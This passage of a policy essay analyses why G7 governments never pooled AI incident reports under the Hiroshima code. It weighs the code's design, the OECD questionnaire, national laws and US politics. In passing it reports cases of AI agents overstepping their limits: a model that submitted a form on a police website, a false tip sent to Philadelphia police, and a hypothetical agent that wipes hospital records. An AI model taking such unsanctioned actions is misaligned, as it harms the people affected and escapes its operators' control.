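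In November, six governments, ten companies and several civil society figures signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which calls for urgent results on incident reporting. It lists the Hiroshima process among earlier efforts that laid the groundwork. The signatories agreed to create a shared public repository, but for material such as test protocols and the non-sensitive results of model evaluations. French President Emmanuel Macron said that participants in the Paris talks had also backed faster sharing of serious incident alerts, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). This support is still far short of a working pool, though it could eventually lead to one, and the Hiroshima process would then deserve a little of the credit.

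Public documents can't rule out private exchanges between governments. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes a partnership, renewed on 13 October, that covers sharing information on frontier AI risks and capabilities. British and Canadian officials may well have discussed particular incidents without saying so, and intelligence agencies have their own channels. Several governments are much less likely to have built a common store of reports and kept it secret while their leaders publicly called for one.

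### A code for organisations, not governments

An obvious explanation is that the code is for companies and other organisations. A pool depends on governments sending reports to one another, and the G7 did not include that among the code's 11 actions. If OpenAI had followed every action since 2023, Japanese officials would still have had no access to a report the company had sent to the British government.

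However, the G7 governments could write promises for themselves into the text. In the preamble they promised to develop monitoring tools, and they kept that promise. They also included a sentence on what states must do under international human rights law. A promise to pass on serious incident reports would have fit alongside these.

The governments did not need the code to pool incident reports. Japan launched the Friends Group, whose members are governments, six months after the G7 issued the code and without amending it. The G7 could have agreed to exchange incident reports in the same way. The code is addressed to companies, which explains why their good behaviour alone could not create a pool, but not why the governments never created one.

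### No recipient, trigger or form

Action 4 doesn't specify who should receive an incident report, what should trigger one or what it should contain. A company that wanted to follow it would have had to work this out for itself, and an official who wanted to start a pool in 2024 would have had few reports to put in it. The vague answers OpenAI and Microsoft gave about telling authorities support this explanation.

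But these are practical gaps, and others have filled similar ones. The OECD had already defined an incident, and in 2025 it published a common reporting form with a severity scale. After that, the main thing missing was a recipient for the reports, which the governments could have chosen themselves. In the same year, six AI companies, most of them direct competitors, agreed on what they would share through the Frontier Model Forum and how recipients could use it. G7 governments have closer ties than those companies and more experience keeping each other's secrets.

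Governments could start before settling all the details. Under Wong's proposal, as EconoTimes describes it, interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each one. They would then test secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and decide afterwards whether a larger arrangement was workable. The G7 could have started the same way in 2024 with a dozen past incidents.

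The missing details probably explain quite well why companies did not regularly send reports to governments under the code, but they explain the lack of a pool less well, because governments that wanted one could have settled those details.

### Filings are public

The OECD publishes filings in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential information. An incident pool built from these filings would therefore have lacked the most useful reports.

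This explains why the filings contain so little about failures, but it is a weaker explanation for why governments set up no incident pool, because a public questionnaire can coexist with a confidential channel. California, for example, keeps its incident reports confidential and will publish only combined data. The G7 governments had also accepted a scheme whose version 1 rules let the OECD request supporting information that it would not publish.

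Many incidents are also safe to publish, at least after a few weeks. Amazon explained the Kiro outage in a public post, and publicizing the false tip to the Philadelphia police posed little danger once they knew about it. Companies mostly left such cases out of their filings because the questionnaire did not ask for them.

### What governments asked the OECD to do

The OECD's instructions explain more of why no incident pool followed. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024) says that the G7's digital and technology working group asked the OECD in 2024 to find ways "to monitor the voluntary application and implementation" of the code. It gives the goal as a widely accepted tool for reporting how organisations foster safe AI. The OECD delivered what the governments had requested, a framework that Bogen and colleagues describe as a "bird's-eye view" of how whole institutions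 develop and deploy AI, which leaves out most individual events.

Once the questionnaire existed, governments concentrated on improving it, a natural next task for officials who had spent two years on it. In Montréal they wanted the filings to be easier to understand. In 2026 they praised a version that smaller firms could manage and wanted more organisations to take part. These improvements were sensible, but none of them brought the governments closer to exchanging incidents.

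One can object that this does not explain why the same governments gave the OECD such narrow instructions. G7 digital ministers met at least five times between March 2024 and October 2026 and could have widened the OECD's task at any of those meetings. The OECD was also well placed to take on more because it already ran an incident monitor.

Even so, the instructions are the best explanation for the form the scheme took. They show that in 2024 governments chose to use the code to learn about companies' practices. It is harder to tell whether the working group rejected a proposal to collect incidents or never discussed one.

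### National laws and other bodies

Governments may also have expected to deal with incidents through legislation. The code referred to more detailed government rules to come, and the EU and California have since adopted laws on incident reporting. An EU official who knew in 2023 that a law was coming could reasonably have thought a voluntary pool wasn't worth the effort.

Several G7 groups share responsibility for AI risks. At Évian, leaders said that frontier AI required information sharing between financial regulators, banks and technology companies, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). 春夏冬 sets out the four existing G7 channels listed in the chair's statement of October 2026: the digital and technology working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from financial authorities, and the Ise-Shima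 Cyber Group, which reports through the foreign ministers.

Suppose someone in another country tampered with an AI agent, which then disrupted payments at a bank in Milan. Under this division, all four groups would have a reason to be interested, but it would not be obvious which should warn Canada. The ministers evidently saw the problem, because they considered creating a high-level group to coordinate the tracks when a serious development involving frontier AI affects several fields at once, though this remained one of several options.

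Canada also looked beyond the existing bodies. In September 2026, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to international counterparts about setting up a new AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

The problem with this explanation is that national laws should make a pool easier to build, since any reports the EU and California receive would finally give governments something to exchange. The timing doesn't fit very well either. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's governor signed the state's act the following month, nearly two years after the G7 issued the code. The EU's law also covers only three of the seven G7 countries, and California is only one American state.

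The laws do create a new obstacle, though. A developer that reports to California can expect officials to follow the act's confidentiality rules, and the act doesn't list foreign governments among the recipients. If the Japanese government then received a summary of the report, the developer would have grounds to complain. A government that wants to join a pool may now have to change its own law first. So national laws explain rather little about why no pool formed in 2024, and more about why one would be awkward to set up today.

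### Weak political support

The change of American administration in January 2025 is an obvious explanation, though perhaps too simple. The following month, the US and the UK refused to sign a statement on AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that over-regulation could hold the industry back (ITPro, *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). In June the G7 leaders issued a roadmap for adopting AI. By December the G7 ministers were presenting a toolkit for small firms as that year's contribution to building on the Hiroshima AI Process (G7, 2025).

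Relations became more difficult in 2026, when Washington blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models shortly before the Évian summit. Euronews (2026) reported that Western allies realised they could suddenly lose access to the best American technology. Leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

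Disputes over access could easily discourage incident sharing. An administration that treats a model as a strategic asset may not want to tell other governments about the model's weaknesses. An ally that has lost access to the model has fewer failures to report and may be less inclined to help. This is a fairly natural inference, but neither motive appears in the governments' public statements.

The best objection to blaming the Trump administration is that the important decisions came earlier, and there was no plan for a pool when President Trump took office. The ministers' work plan of December 2023 had no item on incidents. The G7 gave the OECD its instructions in 2024 and agreed on the questionnaire by the end of that year. All of this happened under the Biden administration, which had itself persuaded AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments.

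Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit statement is also weak evidence that it opposed shared oversight. The UK complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. A confidential exchange of incident reports would be practical and concern security, so the government might well have supported it. Even the White House was demanding in October 2026 that companies disclose incidents, although to American authorities.

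Politics therefore explains little about the original omission, but it explains much of why governments added nothing more ambitious between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, when they had the first filings. It will still matter in 2027, when the US takes over the G7 presidency and will have a large say in the agenda. Canada and France were the only G7 countries among the first signatories of the November declaration in Paris, which remained open to others.

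### What the text ruled out and what governments left undone

Nothing in the code stops governments from exchanging the incident reports they receive, and the preamble lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. But because the code is voluntary, governments could not have used it to force companies to report, so any pool that relied on it would have had gaps. The sentence on intellectual property would also have given companies a reason to withhold some details.

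Two existing arrangements show how the G7 could have added a channel without rewriting the code. The first is the OECD's power under version 1 to request more information. If an AI agent had wiped patient records at a German hospital in the summer of 2025, and its developer had filed a report, the OECD could have privately asked the developer for details and then, with the developer's consent, sent a summary to one official in each G7 country.

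For that to work, the governments would have needed to agree on when the OECD should ask, how it could pass on the answers and which officials should receive them. A G7 working group could perhaps have settled this in a few months. The channel would have been weak, since the power covered only organisations that had filed and the OECD could do little if a company refused. But governments would still have learned which details they needed and which ones companies were willing to give.

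The Friends Group could have supplied the members of an incident pool. It already brings together 70 governments and regional bodies, and its meetings let officials find out whom to call. But that membership may be too large for incident reports, because a developer would hesitate to describe an unfixed vulnerability to so many recipients. A more realistic pool would have started with the G7 and sent the wider group less sensitive summaries once the developer had fixed the problem.

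The Friends Group would have been more useful for reports from organisations that use AI. A ministry in Thailand that runs an American company's model can notice a fault before the company does, and can report it without revealing the company's secrets. Thai organisations could not file under the rules that Bogen and colleagues examined, but that would not have stopped the Thai government from contributing to a pool.

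### The case for a modest scheme

Defenders of the scheme can say it was never meant to collect incidents. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, presented version 2.0 as a way for "a broad range of organisations to share their practices" and so help firms of all sizes adopt AI. On that measure it has done reasonably well, as more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the new version by its launch.

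A stricter scheme might have lost many participants. Bogen and colleagues warn that asking for too much detail may discourage smaller companies in particular, and the same concern applies to incidents. If the OECD had asked every organisation in 2025 to list its failures, some lawyers would surely have advised against filing, and governments might have received neither the incidents nor the descriptions of practices.

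There is also a diplomatic argument against creating a new international body. 春夏冬 points out that it would start a contest over its design and leadership, whereas Japan can bring the existing framework into new discussions as it stands. A modest scheme is also easier to sustain. G7 ministers still praised the questionnaire in May 2026, well into an American administration that had little enthusiasm for international AI rules.

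These are good reasons to keep incidents out of the questionnaire, but they don't justify governments' lack of a separate channel. A South Korean school and a three-person consultancy would not need to take part in a pool. The most important contributors would be the few developers whose models run in many countries, and six of those have already joined a confidential arrangement with each other.

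Stricter reporting requirements would not necessarily reduce participation. Stakeholders told Bogen and colleagues that the loose format could itself deter companies, because they had to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. A short form for serious incidents, with fixed fields and a named recipient, might take less effort than the 39 open questions of version 1.

### The case against it

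In June 2025, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, the president and founder of CAIDP, called the first filings a meaningful step. But they argued that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and they urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable rules. Their objection would apply just as much to a voluntary incident pool.

An essay in *G7 France*, a collection about the Évian summit, proposes a shared G7 mechanism for reporting incidents in which AI agents cause trouble in critical sectors, as the foundation for a joint early warning system. The essay also warns that time for cooperation is running out, because common standards will be more disruptive to impose once countries depend on particular companies' systems.

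Wong argued that most information on the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that develop them, while governments and businesses that use the models may experience incidents that developers' reports miss. Wong pointed to aviation, where reviewing accidents and near misses has helped improve safety standards. The comparison is imperfect, since aircraft of one type are much more alike than the products that companies build on one AI model, but it is still a good argument for including users. The OECD only began to address users properly in version 2.0.

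Bogen and colleagues see considerable value in the framework, but their finding that most answers were general and hard to verify is some of the best evidence for the critics. An official who read every filing from 2025 would learn that most companies have some procedure for handling incidents, but not that a model might submit a form on a police website during a routine exercise, because no one had thought to write a procedure for that.

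The critics are right that governments can't learn about particular failures from a scheme that doesn't collect them, however many organisations take part. But a pool might not have taught them much more. The basic facts of the British test were public within a week of its discovery. A pool would add most in cases that companies prefer not to publish, but companies would also be most reluctant to report those cases. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement suggests that developers will share some sensitive information if they trust the recipients and can limit its use. The G7 would have to try a pool to find out whether developers would trust seven governments, some of which can fine them.
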